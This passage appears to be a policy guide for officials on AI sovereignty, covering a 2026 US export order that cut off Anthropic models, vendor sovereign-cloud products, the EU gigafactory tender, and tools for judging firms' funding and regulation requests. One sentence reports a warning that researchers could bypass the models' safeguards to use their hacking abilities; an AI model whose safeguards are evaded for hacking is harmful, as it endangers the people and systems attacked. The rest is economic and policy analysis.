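A cutoff of this kind happened in June 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. On June 26, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and DW reported Anthropic's announcement that Fable would return worldwide the next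 day.

The cutoff lasted less than three weeks, but it exposed some weak points in sovereignty claims. The order applied to friendly countries as well as rivals, and it relied on a new reading of the law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, so a ministry's lawyers could reasonably have concluded in May that the risk was small. Because the restriction depended on who was using the model, a ministry that reached Fable through servers in its own capital would also have lost access, while a freely downloadable model running on the same servers would have kept working.

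An official can turn this into a test. The applicant names the foreign suppliers whose refusal would do the most damage, the services that must survive and how many days they must last. Engineers then cut the connections and see what still works. A model that users reach over the internet stops at once, while a cloud that foreign staff administer may run until something breaks. Installed chips can keep working for years, but the owner may be unable to replace or add to them. The official therefore learns little about dependence on chips from this test, and also has to check the stock of spares and whether the software would run on another maker's hardware.

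### What vendors sell as sovereignty

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., Stanford, July 2026) examined the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, along with those of smaller firms around the world. It concluded that the American companies' products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers.

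The sovereign cloud services of Microsoft, Google and AWS can be sorted into three tiers. In the weakest, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds controls, such as letting customers keep their own encryption keys so that the company cannot read their data. These controls determine where data is held and protect some of it, but they do not determine which country has jurisdiction over the service. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which would be unnecessary if no such order could bind them.

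In the middle tier, a local company runs the cloud using American technology. S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls, does this with Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, does it with Microsoft's. This increases local control over jurisdiction and operation, but the operators still rely on software they do not own. AWS instead owns a separate European cloud through German subsidiaries, and staff living in the EU run it. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this arrangement gives less protection from foreign law than local ownership does. In the strongest tier, vetted local staff manage systems disconnected from the seller's worldwide network, mostly for defense and intelligence agencies. These systems are meant to keep working after a cutoff, though there are doubts about how disconnected some of them are.

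Nvidia sells complete computing centers, which it calls AI factories, and has led or supported them in 25 countries. The buyer can own the chips, which is a real gain. But switching chipmakers would require rewriting a lot of code, and American export controls can still delay deliveries, as they did for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. OpenAI offers local hosting and adaptation to local languages, but customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. It also chose to shelve a British data center project, so commercial decisions can disrupt a national plan just as government orders can.

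Buying from a domestic company does not necessarily end dependence on foreign suppliers. All the smaller firms in the study still depended notably on Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwanese chip manufacturing, American cloud partners or models from foreign laboratories. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, relies on Nvidia's chips. A rule like Korea's, which requires firms to build a national model independently, does not necessarily cover the hardware the model uses.

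The study draws on public announcements and a selection of companies, and its researchers did not test whether any service would survive a refusal. Stanford's institute has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the researchers consults for Google. If anything, this makes the criticism of those companies more believable. The advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American providers suits the funders better, so it deserves more caution, although the evidence on chips also supports it. Meinhardt and colleagues also found benefits. Many of the products keep public records in the country, and some have given local developers their first proper access to AI chips.

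### What control is worth

Protection against a cutoff is a form of insurance, and an official can value it like one:

yearly value = chance of a cutoff × loss if it happens × share of the loss prevented

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a cutoff that would cost the country €2 billion, an expected loss of €100 million a year. A domestic system that would prevent 80 percent of that loss is worth €80 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs €50 million a year more than the foreign service. If the foreign supplier could switch off the domestic system too, the system would prevent none of the loss and its value would be zero, however likely a cutoff is. Applications will tend to emphasize the likelihood of a cutoff and the size of the loss, which are the same for every applicant. The official needs to know what share of the loss the system would prevent, because only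 that figure depends on the project.

Companies can buy some of this insurance themselves. For example, a bank worried about losing access can sign up a second supplier. Public money is easier to justify where the buyer would not bear most of the loss, as when a hospital's systems fail and patients suffer, or where the state itself runs the service.

A domestic alternative can also give a country bargaining power. If a foreign company charges 160 for a service and a domestic firm could supply it for 130, the foreign company has to lower its price to about 130 to keep the customer. A country that buys a million units at that price saves 30 million, which could justify spending 20 million to keep the domestic service available even if hardly anyone uses it. Applicants can use the same argument to defend a service that nobody wants, so an official should ask for evidence that the foreign price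 fell. The alternative must be independent of the company whose price it is meant to lower. A national cloud that runs on Nvidia chips may help a government bargain with Microsoft, but not with Nvidia.

A government may also want a public service that the market would not provide. Nigeria worked with a local company, Awarri, on an open model for African languages, and India chose Sarvam AI to build an Indian foundational model. This reason for funding doesn't depend on fear of being cut off from foreign AI, and it may not require much national control either, since many firms that build models for local languages adapt American models whose weights anyone can download.

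The simplest objection to national control is its cost. Sovereign versions of cloud services cost more and are harder to run than ordinary ones, and Meinhardt and colleagues consider complete self-sufficiency in AI practically impossible. Countries also duplicate one another's work. If ten of them each spend €300 million training a model for their own civil servants, they spend €3 billion on ten similar models when they could have shared one. Sharing would leave each country dependent on nine partners, but that is still an improvement if the partners are less likely than the present supplier to refuse access, which is probably true among EU members.

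The more realistic aim, then, is interdependence that the state has chosen, in which no single refusal can stop an essential service. The state can often achieve this for less than the cost of a new data center. In the insurance example, suppose a ministry could prevent 60 percent of the loss, worth €60 million, by keeping a downloaded model ready on its existing servers for €5 million a year. The domestic system prevents 80 percent, so it adds only €20 million of protection for another €45 million. It is worth buying if the alternative is doing nothing, but not if the ministry can use the downloaded model instead.

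### The European gigafactories

The European Union is trying to buy continental rather than national control on a very large scale, through AI gigafactories, which are computing centers big enough to train and run the largest AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created the legal basis for them in January 2026. In July, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, invited bids for up to seven sites. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimates that each will need at least €4–5 billion in investment.

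The regulation allowed the EU either to pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure and own the corresponding share of the machines for at least five years, or to commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value. The tender uses the second option. Participating states must at least match the EU's money, so the public could buy time worth about 34 percent of the infrastructure's cost. The consortium pays for the rest, including the building and the running costs.

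| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Chips at first (in equivalents of Nvidia's H100) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money committed per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible later EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The committed money is €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed. Seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion, so the firm commitment, including the minimum match from the states, covers about 6 or 7 percent. The 17 percent cap may also matter more than the announced amounts. To qualify for the full €1 billion of EU money, a large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment, more than the tender's rough estimate for an entire site.

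This guaranteed purchase limits rents better than a grant would, because payments start only after the site passes a technical audit and are spread over five years, and bidders compete partly on price. But the public pays for the hours even if researchers and ministries don't use them, and it gives up the ownership that the regulation's other option would have provided.

The Commission argues that Europe needs far more computing power than public budgets can pay for. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, describes the purchases as a public anchor for much larger private investment, which would let Europe develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure and under its own rules. According to the tender, companies and public administrations will bring their most sensitive work only if they are certain that foreign law cannot reach it. The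 tender also lets companies from OECD countries join the consortia, on the grounds that the EU market may not offer everything a site needs.

Here is how the tender does on the five questions.

| Question | What the tender asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines in an EU member state, with core data kept in the EU | Little |
| Jurisdiction | A lead company under EU control, and EU law for the site's core operations | Services that large global customers run on the site |
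| Operation | Qualified staff of the lead company or site operator, working in the EU, for all critical functions | The capacity that those customers manage themselves |
| Ownership | Approval from a public governance body for any major change of ownership or control | The public owns none of the chips, and the models on offer may be commercial ones |
| Continuity | Backup and recovery plans, and a plan for European-controlled software | The chips can remain foreign |

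This is considerably more than location. The weakest answer is on continuity, the question closest to how politicians have presented the program. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament in 2025 that a European AI was essential for the continent's future independence, but the tender only encourages European chips. It expects European software to be working within the fourth year of operation. Public payments for the first phase last five years, so the software could arrive with little more than a year of payments left.

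Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the chips remain American. If Washington restricted exports, installed machines would keep working, but a site that opened with 25,000 chips could not expand to 75,000. The Commission has tried to reduce this risk. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, it signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders could get the hardware they need. The letters may help in a shortage, but a chipmaker cannot promise that its own government will let it deliver. Anthropic had to comply with the US government's June order.

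The other contested point is who the customers are. The tender allows global cloud companies to rent large parts of a site as "anchor customers" and run that capacity themselves, and the services they provide on it may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. The site must still screen users across its whole capacity, and the public governance body must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that raises security concerns.

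*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the European digital policy organization Open Future, objects that the companies with enough demand to fill such sites will probably include those whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce. The Commission answers that these companies are useful at the start, while European demand is still growing, and bidders must present a plan with deadlines for widening their customer base. Public money also buys a separate share of the time, with the sovereignty conditions attached, and does not pay for the exempt hours.

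Open Future's objection still has force, because the public guarantee helps the consortium finance the whole site, including the part that American companies rent. If those companies left, the chips would stay in Europe, but the site might not earn enough to cover its costs. A consortium could thus end up depending on foreign customers instead of foreign suppliers. Open Future also cites the Commission's finding that owners of new European data centers often lease them to AWS, Microsoft and Google because this brings a quicker return. A gigafactory that relied on the same tenants might well be built without public money, so the evaluators should ask such a bidder what it would build if it received none.

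The Commission postponed the November deadline for AI gigafactory bids to December 3 because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That is weak evidence that the terms are unattractive, since bidders for big contracts tend to wait until the last moment. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later extended the deadline for the medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that states could finish their budget procedures. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Nscale is British, so it can take part, but a company under EU control has to lead the consortium.

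Open Future's deeper objection is to the size of the sites. Building them before the demand exists assumes that European companies, researchers and public bodies will need this much computing, and it pushes them toward the kind of AI that needs it. Sites this big make sense for training the largest models in Europe, since the regulation expects the next generation of those models to need them. Keeping a tax office or a hospital working through a cutoff probably takes far fewer chips, because the state only has to run an existing model. A government could find out how many chips it needs by running the refusal test on its own services before it commits to buying computing hours.

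## What firms' statements and conduct reveal

Engineers can test whether a service survives a cut connection, but they cannot measure what a firm would have spent without public help or the least help it would have accepted. The firm knows both figures and gains by misstating them. An official can still learn something about them from what the firm has told others and what it has already done.

### Why words carry little information

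*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants something different. Speaking costs nothing and the listener cannot check the message, a situation economists call cheap talk. The speaker can still convey something, and how much depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are.

Suppose a project needs somewhere between $0 and $100 million of public money, and the official considers every amount equally likely. The official wants to pay exactly what the project needs, and the firm wants $10 million more than that. If the firm says the project needs $42 million, the official will suspect that it needs only $32 million. Firms that expect this discount will announce higher figures, officials will discount those further, and soon officials will be unable to learn anything from an exact figure.

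A vaguer statement can survive. Let the firm say only that its project is small or large, with the line at $30 million. The official then pays the middle of each range, $15 million for a small project and $65 million for a large one. A firm that needs $20 million wants $30 million, and $15 million is closer to that than $65 million is, so it truthfully calls its project small. (In the model, a firm also dislikes getting far more than it wants, perhaps because a bigger grant brings more obligations.) A firm that needs $50 million truthfully calls its project large. The line has to be at $30 million because a firm with exactly that need wants $40 million, which is equally far from both payments. In general, in millions of dollars,

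line between small and large = 50 − 2 × the extra amount the firm wants

If each firm wants $25 million extra, the line between projects called small and those called large falls to zero. Every firm then calls its project large, so the official learns nothing and pays each of them $50 million. The official also learns nothing from a firm that always prefers more money.

Founders who sincerely think their project deserves more money than the official thinks it does have as much reason to overstate its needs as greedy founders, and their figures are no more informative. A detailed budget doesn't help, because firms can easily add detail to inflated figures.

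The result depends on the speaker facing no penalty for lying and the listener having no way to check. Officials can often find statements where one of these conditions doesn't hold. For example, investors can sue a company that misleads them in a share prospectus, and readers can check a claim that cites a source.

### Why conduct can carry more

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when conduct is informative. Employers in the model cannot see which applicants are able, but able people find a degree easier to complete. If the degree is hard enough, only able applicants will choose to complete it, so having one identifies them even if it taught them nothing.

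Suppose two AI developers, one careful and one careless, would each gain $50 million by convincing a ministry that they are careful. Letting independent testers publish whatever they find would cost the careful developer $10 million, mostly in staff time, and the careless one $70 million, because customers would leave when they read the results. The careful developer would gain $40 million by inviting the testers and the careless one would lose $20 million, so only the careful one invites them. Sponsoring a $40 million safety conference would not help the ministry tell them apart, even though it costs much more than the careful developer pays for testing, because both developers could sponsor one and still gain $10 million.

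A signal is informative only if it costs bad applicants more than good ones, no matter how large the total cost is. The cost must also be a net cost. If a safety measure brings in customers or raises the share price by more than it costs, a developer with no interest in safety would adopt it too.

### Four questions to ask

An official can first check whether the firm tells regulators, investors and the public the same thing. A firm seeking aid has an incentive to tell a ministry that its project cannot go ahead without it, and to tell investors that the project will go ahead regardless. If the two accounts differ, the one given to investors usually deserves more weight, because the firm could be sued for misleading them.

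The official can also ask whether the firm accepts the conditions it recommends for others, because a firm loses nothing by recommending burdens that only its competitors would bear.

One sign of a firm's motives is whether it would support the program if a rival received the money. A company worried about its country's dependence on foreign cloud services should prefer a rival's domestic cloud to none. Any firm can say yes when asked, whatever its motives, but the official can check whether it backed earlier programs from which it had no chance of receiving money. Refusing is some evidence of rent-seeking but not proof, because the firm may have a good reason, such as a belief that the rival would do the work badly.

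The last question is whether the firm has spent its own money on the work. Doing so is a costly signal that it values the work, but it also weakens the case for a subsidy, because a firm that already pays for everything needs no help. The best answer is that the firm has paid for a first stage or a fixed share and can show why it has no reason of its own to pay for more.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

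American officials could apply these questions to a letter OpenAI sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on October 27, 2025. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, recommended ways to keep America's lead in AI. He asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for semiconductor factories, to AI data centers and to makers of AI servers and grid equipment. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially those making metals and grid components such as transformers.

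In an interview on November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, talked about the government providing "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow financing to happen. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) writes that this financing was for data center chips and that Friar answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment. Friar soon withdrew the remark. On November 6, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (quoted in CIOL's *Let the market decide*, 2025). He added that the company had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, but that this was a different matter.

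Administration officials told Bloomberg that they were not considering a backstop, according to *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). The same day, Altman again backed the wider tax credit, calling it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (Babu, *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit*, 2025). When critics pointed to the October letter, he replied that its proposals would support the whole sector, not OpenAI in particular, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025).

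Much of the confusion came from mixing up several kinds of support.

| Support | Who would receive it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Builders of AI data centers, and makers of servers and grid equipment | Lehane requested it, and Altman defended it |
| Grants, loans and loan guarantees | Manufacturers, including makers of metals and grid parts | Lehane requested them |
| Loan guarantees | Chip factories | Altman confirmed talks with the government |
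| Guarantees on financing for data center chips | Whoever buys the chips | Friar suggested them and then withdrew the remark |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers | OpenAI and its lenders | Altman denied having or wanting them |
| Purchases of computing, or a reserve of it | The government, which would decide how to use it | Altman suggested them |

Altman's denial was consistent with the October letter, which asks for guarantees only for manufacturers. It fits less well with a March 2025 letter in which, Warren reports, OpenAI advocated "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, a group that would include OpenAI. Loans differ from guarantees, but both shift the risk of failure onto the public.

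The denial also drew attention to loan guarantees rather than the tax credit. Altman was right that the two are very different, but the credit, which he defended, could cost taxpayers far more. Suppose the government guarantees a $100 loan that has a 10 percent chance of default, and the lender would recover half of it in a default. The guarantee costs taxpayers $5 on average. A 35 percent credit on $100 of construction costs them $35 whether the project succeeds or not. The guarantee would cost as much only if the chance of default were 70 percent. Altman also wrote that the market would deal with OpenAI's mistakes, but with the credit, taxpayers could have paid for up to a third of a data center that turned out to be a mistake.

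SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) put OpenAI among the largest likely beneficiaries of the extension, since it planned to build $500 billion of data centers. The credit on that full amount would be $175 billion, but the actual figure would be lower because the credit might not cover every expense and OpenAI's partners would own some of the sites and collect the credit on them.

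Lehane wrote that the first six sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, represented over $400 billion of investment over three years, and that the company would secure its full $500 billion commitment ahead of schedule. This is good evidence that OpenAI was serious, but it gives little reason to think the company needed help. If the credit raised investment from $500 billion to $550 billion, the public would pay $192.5 billion for $50 billion of additional investment, or nearly $4 for each additional dollar. The credit would have to raise investment to about $769 billion to bring the public cost down to $1 for each additional dollar.

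Warren doubts that OpenAI can pay for its plans, and calculates a gap of up to $300 billion between the $1.4 trillion it has committed over eight years and its expected revenue. The calculation leaves out the revenue OpenAI expects before 2028 and most of the company's costs, so it is only a rough guide. If the gap is real, the credit would put public money into a bet that private investors had so far declined to fund in full. If it is not, most of the credit would pay for data centers that OpenAI was going to build anyway. To support the credit, the official would need a reason to favor one of these outcomes.

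Lehane gave speed as the reason for the request. According to the letter, shortages of electricity and grid equipment caused delays, and some of the equipment took more than two years to arrive. Subsidizing transformer factories would address the equipment shortage directly, but subsidizing data centers would mostly give their builders more money to bid for the same transformers, so the shortage does not justify that part of the request. Altman's list of industries that the policy would help included "fabs, turbines, transformers, steel, and much more", and the case for subsidizing those is stronger than for data centers.

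OpenAI's Lehane recommended that any new federal AI regulation focus on results and include regular reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. He proposed no similar conditions for the tax credit. An official could respond by proposing that the same conditions apply to the credit.

OpenAI does better on the question about rivals, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build data centers and could have claimed the credit. Some of them might have collected more than OpenAI. Seeking help for a whole sector can still be rent-seeking, but it is harder to describe as a favor to one firm.

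In November 2025, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), asked the White House what support it planned for AI companies and whether its staff had discussed a backstop with them. The White House did not answer, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In January 2026, she asked Altman about OpenAI's finances and the circumstances in which it would accept public support, and gave him until February 13 to reply.

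Her letters are not neutral evidence. In the first, she claims that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its commercial data centers, provided under the Defense Production Act, a law for building up strategic industries. But Lehane had suggested that law as a source of money for manufacturers. In the second, she makes the better point that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry.

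The episode is weak evidence of deception, because one executive made a careless remark, another corrected it within a day, and the company had published its actual request. It is much better evidence about the merits of that request. Judging by OpenAI's own account of its plans, most of a credit for its data centers would have been rent.

### Calls for limits in 2026

A year later, OpenAI and its competitors were instead calling on governments and companies to govern the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in an essay on September 12, 2026, and Altman agreed within hours. On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

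On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on the most advanced models:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test and audit them;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- a speed limit would slow the use of each new model to build the next one;
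- the government could control the pace of development at the frontier.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that the speed limit would be a pause of 60 to 90 days and that the government could block training or releases. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for an international pact to keep AI under human control.

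These are requests for rules, so no ministry has to find any money. The four questions need some changes before they fit.

| Question about a subsidy | Version for a rule |
|---|---|
| Does the firm tell every audience the same thing? | The same question |
| Does it accept the conditions it recommends for others? | The same question, now the most important one, because the whole proposal consists of conditions |
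| Would it support the program if a rival received the money? | Would it support the rule if the burden fell mainly on itself? |
| Has it paid for the work itself? | Has it accepted the cost before any law required it? |

The last question is easier to interpret when a firm asks for a rule rather than a subsidy. The case for applying a rule to everyone is no weaker because one firm already follows it, whereas a firm that already pays for its safety work has a weaker case for a subsidy.

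David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments have fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. Where the rules apply to both, fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller firms. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $50 million.

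Congress has not written the threshold that would determine whether the rules apply to both. Amodei describes legislation for frontier AI, which could exempt nearly every startup. That exemption would have a drawback, because some safety advocates worry most about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. An official who wants to test Sacks's charge can watch whether Anthropic argues for a high threshold, which would spare small competitors, or a low one.

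The charge of capture is premature in any case. Congress had passed none of the proposed rules by the start of December, so the most anyone could show is an attempt at capture. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists finance the startups that such rules might burden, so his statement deserves as much skepticism as Amodei's.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. It suggested that they wanted influence over the rules, public favor before the midterm elections and money from investors before going public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of future catastrophe also draws attention away from present problems such as military use. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said that it had recently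 paused training of its most advanced models.

The companies may also gain from a limit on their own spending. In Tullock's model of a contest, two firms competing for a prize of 100 each spend 25 and have an even chance of winning. If a law capped spending at 10, each would still have an even chance and would save 15. Firms in an expensive race therefore have a selfish reason to want a limit that binds all of them, and none of them can get that gain by slowing down alone. If safety were not at issue, a regulator would be suspicious of leading competitors that agreed to hold back their products. But if the race is dangerous, the public also gains from the limit, so the firms' benefit does not settle whether the limit is a good idea.

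The firms' conduct is more informative than their statements. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

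There are reasons to give this less weight. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what schedule it would otherwise have followed. Part of the delay went to protecting the model's weights from theft, which the company had a commercial reason to do. Its shares were also about 8 percent higher in early trading on the day of the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rise may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors did not see a large sacrifice.

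Amodei argues that responsible practices attract good staff, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. If so, the practices partly benefit the company that adopts them, and even a company indifferent to safety might adopt them. They are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity but more likely to last, which matters more to the public.

Anthropic follows some of its own proposals fully and others in part. It has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. It has also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new model to improve the next one, but Parekh notes that this lasts 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A reasonable explanation for the gap is that a company that waits 90 days alone falls behind, while a law would make its competitors wait too. A company that hopes the law never passes could give the same explanation, so whether Anthropic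 keeps pressing for the longer period when Congress drafts a bill would show whether it wants the law.

Amodei also wants the United States to maintain export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. The controls mainly burden chipmakers and Chinese developers. Whatever the policy's merits, Anthropic's support for it reveals little about the company's motives, because the controls do Anthropic little harm and handicap some of its competitors.

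OpenAI's pause is harder to judge, since what the company gave up depends on how long the pause lasted and how the company used its chips in the meantime. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September while calling for a pause in development, and he gave up more by resigning than either company did by publishing an essay. His resignation shows that one informed person believed the danger was real, which is some evidence that the companies' marketing departments did not invent the warnings.

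Firms' positions have also shifted. In 2024 Amodei warned against legislating too early and too prescriptively, but by June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was complaining that political institutions move too slowly for AI. OpenAI has moved further. In 2025 Lehane wanted Congress to protect companies from state laws on the safety of advanced models if they worked voluntarily with the federal testing center, and he warned that federal rules should not come before agreed standards. Models improved a great deal between the earlier and later statements, and a company that never changed its mind would be no more trustworthy. An official could ask whether OpenAI still wants protection from state laws.

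Some critics think the companies want too little regulation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible to make room for an international agreement, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His proposal would slow his company's business without stopping it. A self-interested chief executive would propose this, but so would a sincere one who shares his view of the risks, so an official cannot infer his motive from the proposal's content.

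Amodei's five principles include no request for public money. OpenAI had requested it a year earlier, in a letter that also proposed classified data centers for the government, financed partly by private capital. Under Altman's suggestion of a government computing reserve, the state would own the machines and the gains from them, but would have no stake in OpenAI. The tax credit would give it none of these. The 2026 essays do not make the 2025 request any better or worse, so an official who received both should judge them separately.

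### Comment files and lobbying reports

Public comments like Lehane's letter are a convenient source because anyone can read them. Tran and colleagues studied such comments and found less evidence in those from businesses. They searched the US Federal Register for AI policy questions on which agencies had asked for comments and later responded. They collected 13,698 comments and kept about a fifth after dropping attachments shorter than two pages, supplementary material and duplicates from mass campaigns. A language model then extracted every citation, and the researchers checked its work against 101 comments they had marked up by hand.

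A statistical model compared commenters, holding constant the length of the comment, the organization and the question. A business comment of typical length contained about 4 citations. Universities included 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, and they cited legal sources 94 percent less often. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. This suggests that firms leave the technical argument to the associations that represent them, so an official who reads only a company's own submission could miss part of its case.

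Citations matter for the theory of cheap talk because they let the reader check a claim. Lehane's estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to American output over three years came from an internal OpenAI analysis, which makes it nearly as hard to check as an unsupported assertion. About half of the business comments cited the commenter's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups, and 38 organizations of several kinds accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities, though the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

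The case against capture through comments is limited, because the study measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it, and many of the questions had not yet led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite a separate study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to build a legal record. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has a much larger advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

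American law requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly reports on how much they spent on lobbying, which issues and bills they worked on, which agencies they contacted and who did the lobbying. They do not have to report what position they took or which officials they met. They also do not have to include written comments submitted in public proceedings, so an official needs both the reports and the comments to see what a firm has asked for.

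Total lobbying spending is the least useful figure, because a large company lobbies on dozens of subjects and a regulator may have invited some of the contact. The subject lines and dates are more useful. If a company's public statements concern catastrophic risk but its lobbying report for the same quarter lists a tax credit for data centers, the official has a reason to ask the first question again. If spending on one program jumps between the draft and final eligibility rules, an investigator knows which change to examine, though the jump does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

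### How much a warning sign is worth

Officials who find a warning sign need to know how far it should move them. The rule for this comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 40 percent of funding requests are bad, meaning that most of the money would be rent. A warning sign, such as telling investors and ministers different things, appears in 70 percent of bad requests and 20 percent of good ones. Out of 100 requests:

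| | Bad requests | Good requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign present | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Warning sign absent | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 40 requests with the sign, 28 are bad, so the sign raises the probability that a request is bad from 40 percent to 70 percent. If the sign is absent, the probability falls to 20 percent. An official who rejected every request with the sign would turn away 28 bad requests and 12 good ones, and would still let 12 bad ones through. The sign is a reason to look closely at a request, but it is too weak to decide the outcome.

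The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a request is bad start at 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The sign is 3.5 times as common among bad requests as among good ones, and multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 7 to 3, or 70 percent. A second sign of the same strength would raise the odds to about 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

That second multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that among good requests, and separately among bad ones, having the first sign does not make the second more likely. Signs often overlap. Suppose the second sign is a newspaper accusing the firm of inconsistency. Like the first, it appears in 28 of the 40 bad requests and 12 of the 60 good ones, but newspapers tend to notice the same contradictions as officials. Of the 28 bad requests with the first sign, 21 also have the second, and of the 12 good ones, 6 do. A request with both signs is therefore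 bad in 21 cases out of 27, or 78 percent. Multiplying as if the signs were independent would have given 89 percent and made the official too confident. If every request with the first sign also had the second, the second would add no information.

In the OpenAI case, Warren's letters quote the October letter and Friar's interview, and the press reports cover the same two events, so an official who counted each document as a separate warning would count two facts several times. Favorable signs overlap too. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all called for control of AI on the same day, after months of discussing it in public, so their statements do not independently confirm one another's sincerity.

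In the same way, conduct can lower the probability that a request is bad. If 60 of 100 requests were good, and half of the good applicants and a tenth of the bad ones had already let outside testers publish their results, then 30 good and 4 bad requests would come from applicants who had done so. The probability that one of these 34 requests is bad would be about 12 percent.

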